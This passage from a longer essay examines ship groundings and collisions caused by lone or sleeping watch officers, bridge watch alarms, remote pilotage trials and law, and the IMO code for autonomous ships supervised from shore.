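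At their combined speed, the two vessels would cover 160 metres in about 15 seconds, far too little time to stop a bulk carrier, even an empty one. Rain from the squall blocked the view of four people on one bridge and a fifth on the other vessel, and it would have blocked another lookout's view too. Investigators found that neither vessel had been travelling at a safe speed. The maritime pilot, the master or the skipper could have slowed down before the squall arrived without anyone else's help.

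## The lone officer on an automated bridge: NCL Salten and Solong

In open water, far fewer people keep watch than on *Silver Bin*. Often one officer is on watch, sometimes with a seaman as lookout, while an autopilot turns the rudder to hold a compass heading. More advanced autopilots follow a track on the electronic chart. Neither kind avoids other ships, and a basic one will carry a ship past a turn and onto the shore unless somebody enters a new heading. The rate of dangerous failures without a supervisor, p, is therefore close to one per voyage near a coast. An ordinary ship plainly needs somebody on watch, but it is less clear how reliably one person does the job and how much a lookout and an alarm add.

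### The grounding of NCL Salten

The captain of the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* went off watch at 00:00 on 22 May 2025 and left his second officer in charge. The ship was heading from Averøy to Orkanger in the Trondheimsfjord. *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026), by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that it ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim, at 05:06. According to gCaptain, it had been travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin whose owner, Johan Helberg, slept until a neighbour rang the doorbell. The grounding set off a clay slide, and the residents had to live elsewhere for months.

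The second officer, who was alone on the bridge, admitted to police that he had fallen asleep, according to The Maritime Executive's *Police Arrest Second Officer Reporting He Was Asleep When Ship Grounded* (2025). Inspectors who boarded after a tug pulled the ship free confirmed that the bridge watch alarm was off (The Maritime Executive, *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*, 2025).

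A bridge watch alarm sounds unless the officer on watch responds at set intervals, usually by pressing a button. The International Maritime Organization's performance standard sets the interval at 3 to 12 minutes. When the interval ends, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer does not respond, an alarm sounds there 15 seconds later, and another sounds 15 seconds after that where the master or another officer can hear it. International rules require crews to keep the alarm on whenever the ship is under way at sea. The standard also restricts the controls to the master, so that a tired or irritated officer cannot turn the alarm off.

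On *NCL Salten* this restriction prevented the second officer from switching the alarm on, because the captain had left it off and taken the key with him when he left the bridge. In August 2026 a Norwegian district court gave the captain a 30-day suspended sentence (Levold, 2026, *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*). He had pleaded guilty, explaining that he forgot the alarm because a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him. The court found him inattentive but not deliberately careless. Prosecutors have also charged the second officer, who denies negligence and will probably stand trial in the autumn of 2026.

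Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reported the captain's lawyer's argument that the ship might have run aground even with the alarm on, because of its speed. The alarm could have made a large difference or none, depending on its interval and on when the officer fell asleep. With the interval at 12 minutes, an officer who fell asleep just after pressing the button could sleep for twelve and a half minutes before the alarm reached the captain's cabin. At 16 knots the ship would cover more than six kilometres in that time, and the captain would still have to get to the bridge. With the interval at 3 minutes, the ship would cover less than two kilometres before the alarm reached the cabin.

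Even a watch alarm set to a short interval can sound too late. The master of the ferry *Alfred* almost certainly fell asleep for about 70 seconds in July 2022 while steering by hand close to a Scottish island, according to MarineLink (2024). The ferry ran aground and 41 people were hurt. The autopilot was not the cause, since he was steering by hand, and no watch alarm set within the international limits would have sounded in time.

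### When an officer may keep watch alone

The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and any other available means. Under the international code on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, known as STCW, one officer may be the only lookout in daylight if the officer has judged it safe given the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and if help is available to come to the bridge at once. At night there must be a second person.

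*NCL Salten* may have complied with the night rule. A contributor to a forum thread, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, wrote that the lookout had gone off watch at 04:20 and that the ship grounded in bright daylight. The lookout's departure time is unconfirmed, but the sun does rise before four there in late May. If the contributor is right, the lookout left 46 minutes before the accident because the rules no longer clearly required one. It is sensible to require a lookout in the dark, but an officer who has been on watch since midnight is still sleepy after sunrise.

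### The collision of Solong and Stena Immaculate

At 09:47 on 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the Humber Estuary at about 16 knots. *Solong* was on its regular North Sea route between Grangemouth, Hull and Rotterdam. Riviera, citing interim findings from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), reported that its master, Vladimir Motin, had taken the watch at 07:00 and was alone on the bridge. The tanker had been at anchor since the previous evening with about 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel aboard. Both ships caught fire, and Mark Angelo Pernia, a *Solong* crew member working near the bow, died.

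Neither ship had a dedicated lookout. The tanker's second officer was on a 12-hour anchor watch, and the tanker's operator, Crowley, maintained that it had complied with the rules for ships at anchor, which differ from those for ships under way. Motin told the court that visibility was good enough for him to do without a lookout on *Solong*, but the MAIB, quoted by gCaptain, described it as patchy, varying between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles.

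At 16 knots, a lookout relying on eyesight might have seen the tanker much too late, with 56 seconds' warning if it came into view at 0.25 nautical miles, or in plenty of time, with seven and a half minutes' warning at 2 nautical miles. The tanker was visible on radar for 36 minutes, or almost ten nautical miles at that speed, according to The Independent's *Russian captain jailed over deadly North Sea tanker crash*. A second person would have helped most by also watching the radar or by asking the master what he planned to do about the ship ahead.

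Motin said he first mistook the tanker for a slow-moving ship, then tried to turn when it was one nautical mile away, less than four minutes before impact. He said that when *Solong* did not respond, he suspected the steering gear, because of a recent warning about a sister ship, and tried to reset it. The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Boxship Solong Convicted of Manslaughter for Deadly Allision* (2026) reported that he now believes he pressed the wrong button and left the autopilot on. He said new stickers on the controls had confused him. He did not slow down, attempt an emergency stop or sound an alarm.

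A jury convicted Motin of manslaughter by gross negligence, and he received six years in prison. The judge, Andrew Baker, found his account "extremely implausible" and thought the facts suggested "a ship unaware of the ship ahead", according to TASS's *London court sentences Russian captain Motin to six years in prison* (2026). If Motin was telling the truth, he noticed the danger but failed to take control from the autopilot, so clearer controls might have saved the ship. Better controls would have made no difference if, as the judge believed, he never noticed the danger in time.

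A similar confusion caused at least one other ship to run aground. In 2015 the captain of the Norwegian ferry *Godfjord* mistakenly believed he had switched on the autopilot. While he did some paperwork, the ferry turned steadily to port until it ran aground. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident* (2017), the lookout had never come up to the bridge, so nobody else was there to notice the turn or ask about it.

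Motin had also turned off *Solong*'s watch alarm. The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”* (2026) gives the alarm's interval as 30 minutes, which would exceed the international maximum of 12. Motin insisted that he had neither slept nor left the bridge. If so, the alarm would not have prevented the collision, because an officer who is awake can keep pressing a button without looking at the radar. Restricting the alarm's controls to the master did not help either, because the master was on watch.

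### Kairit: a second person in time

On the cargo ship *Kairit*, a second person prevented an accident, though partly by luck. The ship left Mukran in Germany on the evening of 12 October 2024 with 4,400 tonnes of wheat and a crew of eight. The chief officer took over the watch at midnight. He had probably been awake from about seven in the morning until ten at night, while the ship loaded and prepared to sail, and then slept for at most two hours. His records still met the international rules on rest, according to the Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025).

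At 05:05 *Kairit* entered a traffic separation scheme, a system of one-way lanes for ships, between Sweden and Denmark, and was due to turn about 45 minutes later. At about 05:40 the chief officer sent the lookout to check the ship and measure any water under the cargo holds. The officer then fell asleep in a bridge chair, and the ship went straight on at eight knots. Swedish traffic controllers noticed the missed turn but could not reach anyone on board. From 06:18 Danish controllers tried radio calls, radio alerts and a telephone call to the company, which also failed to reach the ship.

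The master came up to the bridge at about 06:50 to start his watch. He found the telephone ringing, radio alarms sounding and the chief officer asleep. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. He answered the telephone and turned the ship himself. If the watch had changed half an hour later, the ship would have travelled another four nautical miles at its speed of eight knots.

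The watch alarm was off, and neither officer could remember whether anyone had turned it on. If it had been on, set to the longest permitted interval, it would probably have sounded in the master's cabin by about six. Much of the alarm's value lies in alerting someone else, because the alarm on the bridge might not have woken the chief officer. He had slept through half an hour of calls, and investigators thought he was in deep sleep.

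*Kairit*'s manning made such a failure more likely. Only two officers kept watch, so each had to cover 12 hours a day at sea, in addition to work in port. Malta, where the ship was registered, required a crew of eight, and the ship had only eight cabins. The investigators thought the chief officer sent the lookout away because he had too few people for the work, not simply because he had grown complacent. After the incident the company added a third officer to the watch rota.

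A second person on the bridge helps less when it is unclear who is keeping lookout. In September 2026, a Swedish court convicted both the captain and the maritime pilot of the cargo ship *Misje Verde*, which had run down a pleasure boat and killed a mother and daughter. Each had relied on the other to keep lookout, according to The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Court Finds Captain and Pilot Negligent in Summer Boating Accident*. Both denied guilt and reportedly plan to appeal.

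### How often officers fall asleep

The best counts of accidents caused by officers falling asleep on watch come from Norway. Larsen, Skjemstad and Michaelsen (2023), in *Årsaksanalyse av grunnstøtinger og kollisjoner i norsk farvann*, analysed 607 groundings and 73 collisions from 2014 to 2022. The official accident database lists a person's action as a direct cause in 434 of these 680 accidents. In about 56 of the 434 (13%), that action was falling asleep on watch. In 1984–2013 the share was 37%, making it the most common human cause. Larsen and colleagues think the watch alarm probably contributed to the decline.

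These figures are shares, so they do not directly show how much the number of sleep-related accidents fell. If the yearly number of accidents with other human causes stayed the same, sleep-related accidents fell by about 75%. If it doubled, they fell by only about half. The older figure is also an average over thirty years, and international rules made the alarm compulsory in stages from 2011, so part of the fall may have come before the alarm was required. Still, even part of a fall of half or more would be a large effect for a device as simple as a button and a buzzer.

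Inattention, by contrast, rose from 4.2% to 40% of the indirect human causes, while "inadequate observation" fell from 26% to about 6%. Larsen and colleagues suspect that officials have partly renamed the same problem. Together, the two categories rose from about 30% to about 46%, so a change of label could explain more than half of the rise in inattention, but not all of it. They suggest that automation complacency on more modern bridges may be another reason.

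### Poor supervision or unenforced rules?

These accidents could have happened because people are bad at supervising automation, or because nobody enforced rules that would have worked. Considering what would have happened on each ship if the crew had obeyed every rule helps separate the two explanations.

On *Kairit*, a lookout on the bridge would very probably have woken the chief officer or called the master, and the alarm would have been a second safeguard. The same is true of the cargo ship *BBC Marmara*, which ran aground in 2021 while its officer, who had been drinking, was asleep and alone. Company policy required a lookout in the dark, but the crew falsified the logs to show one and often disabled the watch alarm, which they considered "an inconvenient distraction", according to The Maritime Executive's report on the MAIB investigation. For sleeping officers, then, the evidence mostly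 favours better enforcement, and the Norwegian figures are consistent with that. The case of *NCL Salten* is less clear because the rules may not have required a lookout at that hour.

On *Solong*, by contrast, an officer who was awake but inattentive would have pressed the alarm's button and sailed on, even if the alarm had been switched on. A lookout might have caught the mistake, and the rules gave good reason to post one in patchy visibility, but a lookout is another human supervisor who can also lose concentration. Recorded inattention rose in Norway at a time when more ships had alarms, which suggests that the alarm works better against sleep than against boredom. Drawing on accidents of this kind, the MAIB said in its annual report for 2024 that it saw no sign of a decline in collisions and groundings of merchant ships, and that there was a need to "radically rethink the role of human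 watchkeepers", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Enforcement is difficult because inspectors board ships in port, while crews break these rules at sea. Maltese inspectors found numerous deficiencies on *Kairit*, but foreign port inspectors gave it relatively clean reports. The owners took the ship off the Maltese register within three weeks of the near-grounding, after Malta tightened its demands. Courts usually act only after an accident, and fear of punishment does little to stop a captain from forgetting to switch on the alarm. An alarm that started automatically when the ship left the quay would have prevented his mistake without any inspector.

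Crews that neglect one safeguard also tend to neglect others, so two safeguards can protect a ship little better than one. Suppose that officers fall asleep on one watch in 1,000, that one watch in ten lacks a required lookout, and that the alarm is off on one in ten. If these failures are independent, all three coincide on one watch in 100,000. If the same tenth of ships neglect both the lookout and the alarm, all three coincide on one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but an overstretched crew or a careless master is likely to cause both omissions, as on *BBC Marmara*.

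Officers whom the alarm wakes in time rarely appear in accident files, so these cases don't show that most ships sail with their alarms off. In an invented example, officers fall asleep on 100,000 watches, and the alarm is on during 90,000 of them.

| | Alarm on | Alarm off |
|---|---|---|
| Watches with a sleeping officer | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that end in a grounding | 0.1% | 5% |
| Groundings | 90 | 500 |

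Investigators would find the alarm off in 500 of the 590 groundings, or 85%, although it was off on only a tenth of the watches. The more effective the alarm is, the higher that percentage will be. The accident files would also omit the 99,410 officers who slept without running aground. In open water an autopilot can hold a safe course for hours while the officer sleeps, and nobody ashore may ever find out.

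If inspectors recorded whether the alarm was off on ships that had no accident, analysts could compare the share of those ships with the alarm off to the share among ships that ran aground. *Kairit*'s managers now check how crews use the alarm during audits and inspections across their fleet, which could supply some of the missing data. The checks would have to rely on more than the logbook, since the crew of *BBC Marmara* had falsified their logbook to satisfy this kind of audit.

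## Pilotage from shore, and pilotage of ships without a crew

The traffic controllers who saw *Kairit* miss its turn knew where the ship was but could not get anyone aboard to answer. In remote pilotage, a licensed maritime pilot directs a ship from shore and never boards it. The pilot would know much more about the ship than those controllers did, but would depend just as heavily on its crew. The International Maritime Pilots' Association's *R-Pilot Phase 2 Report* (2025) distinguishes remote pilotage from vessel traffic services, which only advise ships, and from the service at Rotterdam, where pilots ashore guide ships in bad weather to a place where a colleague can board safely and take over.

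### How a maritime pilot directs a ship from ashore

DanPilot, a Danish public pilotage company, and the equipment maker Danelec have been testing a system on ships passing through the entrance to the Baltic. It uses the ship's voyage data recorder, which resembles an aircraft's flight recorder. A server on board copies the recorder's data and sends it, usually by satellite, to a control centre. The maritime pilot there sees the ship's electronic chart, its radar image and readings of what the ship is doing. The bridge team has a tablet, a microphone and a loudspeaker, so the team and the pilot can talk, type, draw on a shared screen or use video.

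A maritime pilot working from shore first reviews the passage plan and the ship's condition with the master. The pilot then orders a course or speed, an officer repeats the order, and somebody on the bridge turns the wheel or sets the engine. The pilot checks from the readings that the ship is responding. Managers at Finnpilot, Finland's pilotage company, said that this requires at least the ship's position, speed, rate of turn, rudder angle and propeller pitch, all without delay. This is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving, because nobody ashore touches the controls.

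If the data link fails, the maritime pilot can still talk to the bridge by radio or mobile phone, but has much less information. If those fail too, the master has to continue alone, slow down or anchor. At ten knots a ship covers about 300 metres a minute, and a narrow channel may leave no room to stop. Stopping is easier for remotely operated mining machines, some of which do so automatically when the operator no longer responds.

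Random outages would matter little, since a link that works 99.9% of the time would be down for about five seconds of a 90-minute passage. But a blackout could cause a common-cause failure, disabling the ship's engines, steering and data link together when the crew most needs help. The International Maritime Pilots' Association also points out that the recorder and the server are single points of failure in the Danish system. If either breaks down, a ship could be in a compulsory pilotage area with nobody qualified directing it.

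### What a maritime pilot loses by staying ashore

*Remote Pilotage* (Bouyssou Chen, 2026) reports the opinions of ten marine accident investigators from eight countries on piloting ships from shore. One said that a maritime pilot ashore might not see a dangerous situation developing in time and would not hear the bridge lookouts voice concerns. Another worried about the loss of sensory input. An automation expert from the mining industry replied that smell is the only sense machines cannot yet replace.

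A 2018 test in Helsinki gives some reason to doubt this. The captain of the ferry *Suomenlinna II* steered it from a control centre ashore, using equipment from the engineering company ABB. According to Rinkinen's 2021 book on remote pilotage, written for the Finnish pilots' association's library, ABB was pleased with the result. The captain said that the ferry went anywhere at the slightest movement of the joystick and was too hard to predict from ashore. However, the ferry was unusually sensitive and he was steering it himself, whereas a maritime pilot who gives orders to a helmsman needs less feel for the ship.

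The crew may be a bigger problem than the missing sensations. On the bridge, a maritime pilot can see that an officer is tired or has misunderstood an order. *Remote Piloting in an Intelligent Fairway* (Lahtinen, Valdez Banda and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 148 maritime pilots in the Nordic countries, Estonia and the United States. Of these, 97% said crews expect the pilot to handle communication with tugs, other ships and the port, 72% said crews expect the pilot to steer, and 48% thought crews could not manoeuvre their ships safely on their own. Remote pilotage would hand much of this work back to those crews. Only about 17% of the pilots who received the survey answered it, and pilots have an interest in appearing indispensable. But the crews' weak English and unfamiliarity with local radio channels would be hard to compensate for from shore.

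Working ashore also has advantages for the pilotage itself. The layout of bridge equipment varies from ship to ship, whereas a control centre can give its maritime pilots the same screens every day. They could also work in shifts, so that on the long passages inside the Great Barrier Reef a colleague could take over whenever a maritime pilot needed sleep.

### The danger of boarding

The main safety argument for remote pilotage is that it protects maritime pilots, who board by climbing unsecured up a ladder of rope and wood while the ship and the pilot boat move independently. Bouyssou Chen, citing reports on ladder accidents, puts the number of maritime pilots who die on duty at two a year worldwide. The number may be higher in some years, since Lahtinen and colleagues count four deaths from ladder falls in the United States alone between January 2006 and February 2007. Boat crews are also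 in danger. Two Finnish boat operators died in December 2017 when their boat capsized just after a maritime pilot had boarded a ship.

Waiting for a pilot to board can also endanger the ship. Rough weather delayed the maritime pilot who was due to bring the *New Carissa* into port in Oregon, so the captain anchored two nautical miles offshore. The anchor dragged overnight, and the ship ran aground and broke in two.

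*Mapping safe maritime pilotage* (Preston, 2026) quotes the secretary general of the International Maritime Pilots' Association as saying that a maritime pilot boards a ship somewhere in the world every ten seconds. That makes about 3.2 million boardings a year, so two deaths a year would be about six per ten million boardings. Whether avoiding those deaths is worth having a less effective pilot depends on how many accidents a pilot on board prevents, and estimates of that differ widely. The association credits pilotage with cutting risk by a factor of at least 528, which is equivalent to an Rp of 99.8%. The studies that Gucma and Łazuga reviewed put Rp at 50% to 80% for groundings.

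The association also puts very serious casualties at less than one per ten million acts of pilotage, which must exclude deaths on the ladder. If the rate were exactly one, conventional pilotage would have seven fatal or very serious events per ten million acts, six of them during boarding. Remote pilotage would be safer by this measure if it had fewer than seven very serious casualties per ten million acts.

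With an Rp of 60%, ships without a maritime pilot would have only 2.5 such casualties, so even an ineffective pilot ashore would be an improvement. If the factor of 528 is right, ships without a maritime pilot would have 528, and a pilot ashore would have to prevent all but seven of them. This comparison is crude, because a wrecked tanker can do far more harm than a fall from a ladder, and because the usual estimates of Rp cover accidents of every size. Still, it would be difficult to justify continuing to send maritime pilots aboard by ladder on safety grounds without first establishing which estimate is closer to the truth.

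### Four simulated passages to Rauma

Lahtinen and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland, argue that remote pilotage could improve safety by removing human factors from onboard pilotage. In the same paper, they accept that moving the pilot off the ship keeps people involved and shifts the risks elsewhere. The second statement is more convincing. They went on to test whether a pilot could do the job from another room.

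In December 2019 a maritime pilot with more than ten years' experience took a simulated 169-metre container ship up the fairway to Rauma four times. On the first run he worked apart from the crew, using a movable bridge camera, the ship's radar picture, four cameras along the fairway and the portable navigation unit that pilots normally carry aboard. The researchers took away the bridge camera for the second run and the radar picture as well for the third, and he made the fourth run from the bridge.

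The ship's track differed little between runs, although on the first, when the pilot had every aid available, the ship drifted to the southern edge of a straight section. He used the camera heavily when he had it and otherwise relied on his portable unit, which received nearly 80% of his recorded glances during the turn on the third run. He said afterwards that he could pilot a real ship this way in similar conditions if the crew communicated and manoeuvred well. The captain and chief officer were less comfortable, and when he was silent for a long time before a turn, they became nervous and began to distrust him. Lahtinen and colleagues therefore want standard rules on what each side should say and when.

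The conditions were very favourable, with a wind of 15 knots, visibility of ten nautical miles and no other traffic. Data reached the maritime pilot without delay, and the two officers were experienced Finnish master mariners, unlike many of the crews in the survey. The pilot lost equipment over the runs as he gained practice, so the practice could have hidden the effect of the missing equipment. Lahtinen and colleagues conclude only that remote pilotage may be safe in this fairway under controlled conditions, and four runs by one person can support little more than that.

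Rauma had almost 12,000 ship visits and five groundings in 2009–2019, and four of the groundings happened with a maritime pilot aboard. At that rate, it would take decades of real passages to tell whether remote pilotage had made groundings more or less common.

Lahtinen and colleagues suggest first using pilotage from shore in place of pilotage exemption certificates. This gives it a lower standard to meet, because ships using these certificates now sail without a maritime pilot, and one ashore would give their officers a second opinion. The gain might be small, however, since ships using the certificates in Norway had almost the same accident rate as ships with a maritime pilot aboard.

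### Finland's law, and practice in other countries

Finland made remote pilotage legal in 2019, before anyone there had a working system. Rinkinen traces the change to the government of Juha Sipilä, which wanted to cut regulation and encourage digital experiments. A pilotage company can now apply for a permit of up to five years for particular routes and ships if it shows that the service will not endanger shipping or the environment. The master may refuse remote pilotage and ask for a maritime pilot aboard, and the maritime pilot may refuse or stop it on safety grounds. The maritime pilot is responsible for the pilotage unless the technology, the working method or a broken connection prevents them from piloting. The law does not require a particular technology, but the government's proposal called for starting on easy routes and excluding large passenger ships and tankers.

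In 2021 Finnpilot expected to run its first trial in early 2022 and to see the first permit applications in 2025, but in 2026 remote pilotage in Finland was still at the trial stage, according to TalksOnLaw's *autonomous ships*. Money is one likely reason. Lahtinen and colleagues cite a Danish government estimate that remote pilotage could save 55% to 60% of the direct costs of pilotage, but many people in the Finnish industry told Rinkinen that nobody would invest in the equipment. A pilotage company would save on boats and travel, while shipowners might have to pay for much of the equipment installed on the bridge.

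Other countries allow pilotage from shore within limits. The entries below come from Rinkinen, Bouyssou Chen and the International Maritime Pilots' Association. The entries for Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Romania and Estonia date from 2021.

| Country | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Trials at the entrance to the Baltic | Only where pilotage is recommended, not compulsory |
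| Italy | Up to a third of all pilotage | Ferries that call regularly, with a certified captain |
| Netherlands, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania | Shore pilotage as an additional service | At Rotterdam, a maritime pilot boards later |
| Portugal | Remote pilotage when boarding is unsafe | The master must agree and port safety rules apply |
| France | Shore pilotage in some waters | On the Gironde estuary, only in good weather |
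| Norway, Romania, Estonia | Direction from another ship | Not from land |

Portugal permits pilotage from shore because bad weather makes it dangerous for pilots to board, while the Gironde maritime pilots offer it only in good weather. Both rules make sense, because the conditions that make climbing aboard most dangerous also make a ship hardest to direct from a screen on shore.

Italy has the most experience with shore pilotage. Rinkinen reports that the country has had no accidents with it and that it costs a third of the usual price. But the captains who use it visit the same ports repeatedly and hold certificates for the purpose. They may hardly need a pilot, so the Italian record cannot show how shore pilotage would work with a crew new to the port.

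### The maritime pilots' own study

The International Maritime Pilots' Association began an international study in November 2024 and aims to run trials in compulsory pilotage waters. In the first phase, Preston and colleagues at the University of York are building a model of how pilotage works now, using written procedures, conversations with maritime pilots and a visit to a training school. By February 2026 they had found that the master and the maritime pilot exchange information throughout the passage, not just in the opening briefing, and that language barriers can slow them down. They plan to use accident reports to find out where this exchange fails.

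For the second phase, the association asked manufacturers to propose systems. Three companies did so, and one withdrew because it offered only cybersecurity. Experienced maritime pilots set out the tasks in a passage, from preparation to berthing, and assessors rated how well each of the other two systems supported those tasks. The assessors also looked at whether each system could work on different ships, serve many ships at once and resist cyberattack. They interviewed each developer for a day in London and sent the developers the factual descriptions for correction.

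The system from the Norwegian company AD Navigation helps an expert on a nearby vessel moor tankers at offshore installations. Its radio link reaches only 500 metres, and the maritime pilot has no radar picture. The DanPilot system did better, and the assessors praised its communication tools. However, it gave no camera view by day or night, relied heavily on satellite positioning and had gaps in communication with tugs. The maritime pilot could see the ship's radar image but could not adjust the radar. The assessors found neither system ready for the planned trials and decided to issue a second, more detailed call in late 2025. In 2026, Bouyssou Chen still described the technology submitted so far as too immature for trials.

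The finding is narrow because the assessment was a desk study of only two products. Several other manufacturers that the association approached chose not to take part. The assessment also left out waters where pilotage is only recommended, which is where DanPilot uses its system.

The rating scale favours existing practice, because a task gets the lowest risk rating only if nothing changes. An alternative that worked just as well would be rated one grade worse. The assessment therefore measures how closely a system reproduces pilotage on board, which may be a poor guide to whether ships would have more accidents.

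The association has an obvious interest in the outcome because it represents the people whose jobs would change. Its executive committee commissioned the study, and maritime pilots make up the project board. The association had already argued that remote pilotage could not replace a maritime pilot on board, as Carey (2017) noted in *All Hands off Deck?*. It now says it wants neither to promote nor denigrate the idea, and it brought in the Canadian Coast Guard and Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society.

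DanPilot, whose interests are opposed to the association's, agreed that its system is for ships in transit and not for ports, and preferred that the association not test it independently on the St. Lawrence River. That makes the verdict on this system credible, but it does not show whether a better system could work.

### A compulsory pilotage area and a ship with nobody aboard

All these systems rely on a crew to carry out the maritime pilot's orders. An autonomous ship may have no crew, bridge or pilot ladder. Davies writes in *Pilotage of autonomous and remotely-controlled ships* that pilotage rules could prove "a profound legal obstacle" to such ships.

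Carey explains why existing pilotage law fits ships without a crew badly. An English court held in 1918 that pilotage begins only once the maritime pilot is on board. The law also depends on a master who can overrule the pilot's serious mistakes. If software steers and an operator watches from another country, it is hard to say who the master is or how that person could step in. The new international code for autonomous ships requires a human master, who may be ashore, but each country still makes its own pilotage law. In Britain, a master who sails without a maritime pilot where one is compulsory commits an offence, so a remote operator could be prosecuted if a court treated them as the master.

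Liability is also unsettled. A shipowner normally pays for a maritime pilot's mistakes, because the law treats the pilot as the owner's servant while aboard. Carey doubts this would hold for someone ashore, working with poorer information and without the master alongside. If a court decided the person was giving traffic advice rather than pilotage, the port authority might have to pay.

A single international rule is unlikely soon. Texas alone has six pilotage authorities, and a ship needs three pilots to get from the mouth of the Mississippi to New Orleans. Davies told TalksOnLaw that he expects local governments to resist crewless ships because pilotage protects their communities and brings in revenue.

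### Four possible answers

Putting a maritime pilot aboard would satisfy the wording of most laws and ensure that someone was on the ship if the remote operator's link failed. But the pilot would again have to board by ladder, and the ship would need controls and a place to stand. Some designers want to leave these out, partly so that pirates cannot steer the ship away. The pilot would also have to operate an unfamiliar machine with no crew to help, which could lead to new accidents. If the pilot made a mistake, the remote operator might be unable to take back control.

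A maritime pilot could instead sit beside the operator in the remote operations centre. They could talk as easily as on a bridge, but both would rely on the same sensors, so a false position could mislead them both. A maritime pilot in the port's own centre could check the ship's data against local radar and fairway cameras, but would have to work with the operator over a link. In either place, somebody would have to decide who has final authority, since Weintrit, in *e-Navigation vs. Autonomous Navigation Challenges for Marine Pilots*, warns of unclear authority between maritime pilots, remote operators and the systems on board.

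The third possibility is to give the remote operator a pilotage exemption certificate. Britain, Australia and Canada issue these certificates to individuals, and some places require applicants to be citizens or permanent residents. Southampton requires assessments on board and a number of recent passages, which an operator cannot complete on a ship that carries nobody. Port authorities could count supervised remote passages instead, and on a short fixed route an operator might soon know the water better than most captains. An operator who looks after ships bound for dozens of ports could not keep up that knowledge. Norway's good results with certificate holders would not necessarily apply to remote operators, because the Norwegian officers learned the coast from the bridge.

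Singapore, South Africa and Hong Kong can exempt a ship itself from pilotage, which comes closest to approving its software. Carey thinks such laws could more easily accommodate autonomous ships, although Singapore in practice also requires the master to complete a course. Proving that the software is good enough would be difficult. Norwegian ships with a maritime pilot aboard had about 16 accidents per 100,000 sailings. To show with 95% confidence that software did better, a ship would need about 19,000 passages without an accident, which would take 26 years at two passages a day. A port would therefore have to rely mostly on evidence from simulation, near misses and supervised passages. It might approve the software for one route in good weather long before approving it for the whole port.

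### Local knowledge in software

In 1882 an English judge called the maritime pilot "a kind of living chart". Software could provide much of a pilot's local knowledge. It can store depths, tides, turning points, speed limits and the port's reporting rules, and recall them reliably at any hour. The Rauma test setup also supplied data on wind, waves, currents and water depth, so a ship could update some of its local information during the passage. With enough recorded traffic, software could learn where ferries usually cross or how ships of a certain size take a bend.

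Software could not account for what nobody has measured or recorded, such as a sandbank that has moved since the last survey. A maritime pilot may notice that the water looks wrong, or hear about the change from a colleague who came through that morning. Maritime pilots also do much of their job by talking to people. They can ask a tug master to wait, or use a shared language to persuade a fishing skipper to move. Software could send a standard message, but it would be less able to detect whether a skipper had understood and was going to comply. A person ashore could do some of this by radio, which is a reason to keep a local maritime pilot available even if software handles the steering.

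Maritime pilots also judge conditions independently of the shipowner and can refuse to take a ship in when it is too dangerous. An owner's software would follow limits that the owner or its supplier set. The port could keep an independent power to refuse ships by setting its own limits on wind, visibility and traffic for crewless ships, and by having someone on duty who can tell a ship to wait outside.

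## Autonomous ships supervised from shore

If a port orders a crewless ship to wait outside, someone must be able to stop the ship. Under the voluntary code adopted in May 2026 by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, that person is the ship's master, who may be in an office in another country. A binding version should follow in 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

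IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels where practicable. The Code applies when software or a person ashore takes over or supports work that the crew would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, and when the existing rules don't fit. An autonomous ship under the Code may still have a full crew. Better automation alone does not bring a ship under the Code, so an ordinary autopilot like the one on *Solong* would not be enough.

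### A master who may be ashore

The master is responsible whoever or whatever is steering. Different people can be master during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to learn the ship's situation before taking over. The master may work from a remote operations centre if no one is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone else is.

Read literally, that last rule would require a master aboard even when a maritime pilot or a repair technician boards a crewless ship. It also fits badly with the Code's chapter on rescue, which requires a crewless ship to be able to shelter people picked up from the sea and let them talk to the remote operations centre. The master could hardly get aboard before they did. IMO could remove the problem by limiting the rule to crew and planned passengers.

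The people managing the ship, aboard or ashore, must be able to understand the system's output, check its decisions and override it. The override has to be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides. Such an override might have helped on *Solong*, whose master said he had pressed the wrong button and left the autopilot on. Remote operators need qualifications at least as high as those required of seafarers doing the same work, plus training in remote operation.

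Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, saw a contradiction in a late draft of the Code, which defined autonomous functions as running without human intervention but also required human oversight. These conflict less than they appear to, because a function can run without intervention while someone is able to intervene. Friedman also doubted that a ship could be fully autonomous if it needed a minimum number of people aboard. The adopted text largely resolves this by letting remote operators fill the required posts.

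A more serious problem is that a company can name a master who has the responsibility but lacks the information, time or controls to act on it. Da Luz calls this a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. To prevent it, the Code requires that operators have "ample time and sufficient information" to take charge. They are also expected to be ready at all times to take over from the software without putting the task at risk.

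Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests that this expectation is unrealistic for a person who has watched an uneventful screen for hours. The Code addresses this difficulty by requiring companies to design watch duties that keep people attentive, but it does not explain how. A company could meet this requirement on paper with a rota and a training course, but only tests or experience in service would show whether its operators stayed attentive.

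### As safe as a conventional ship

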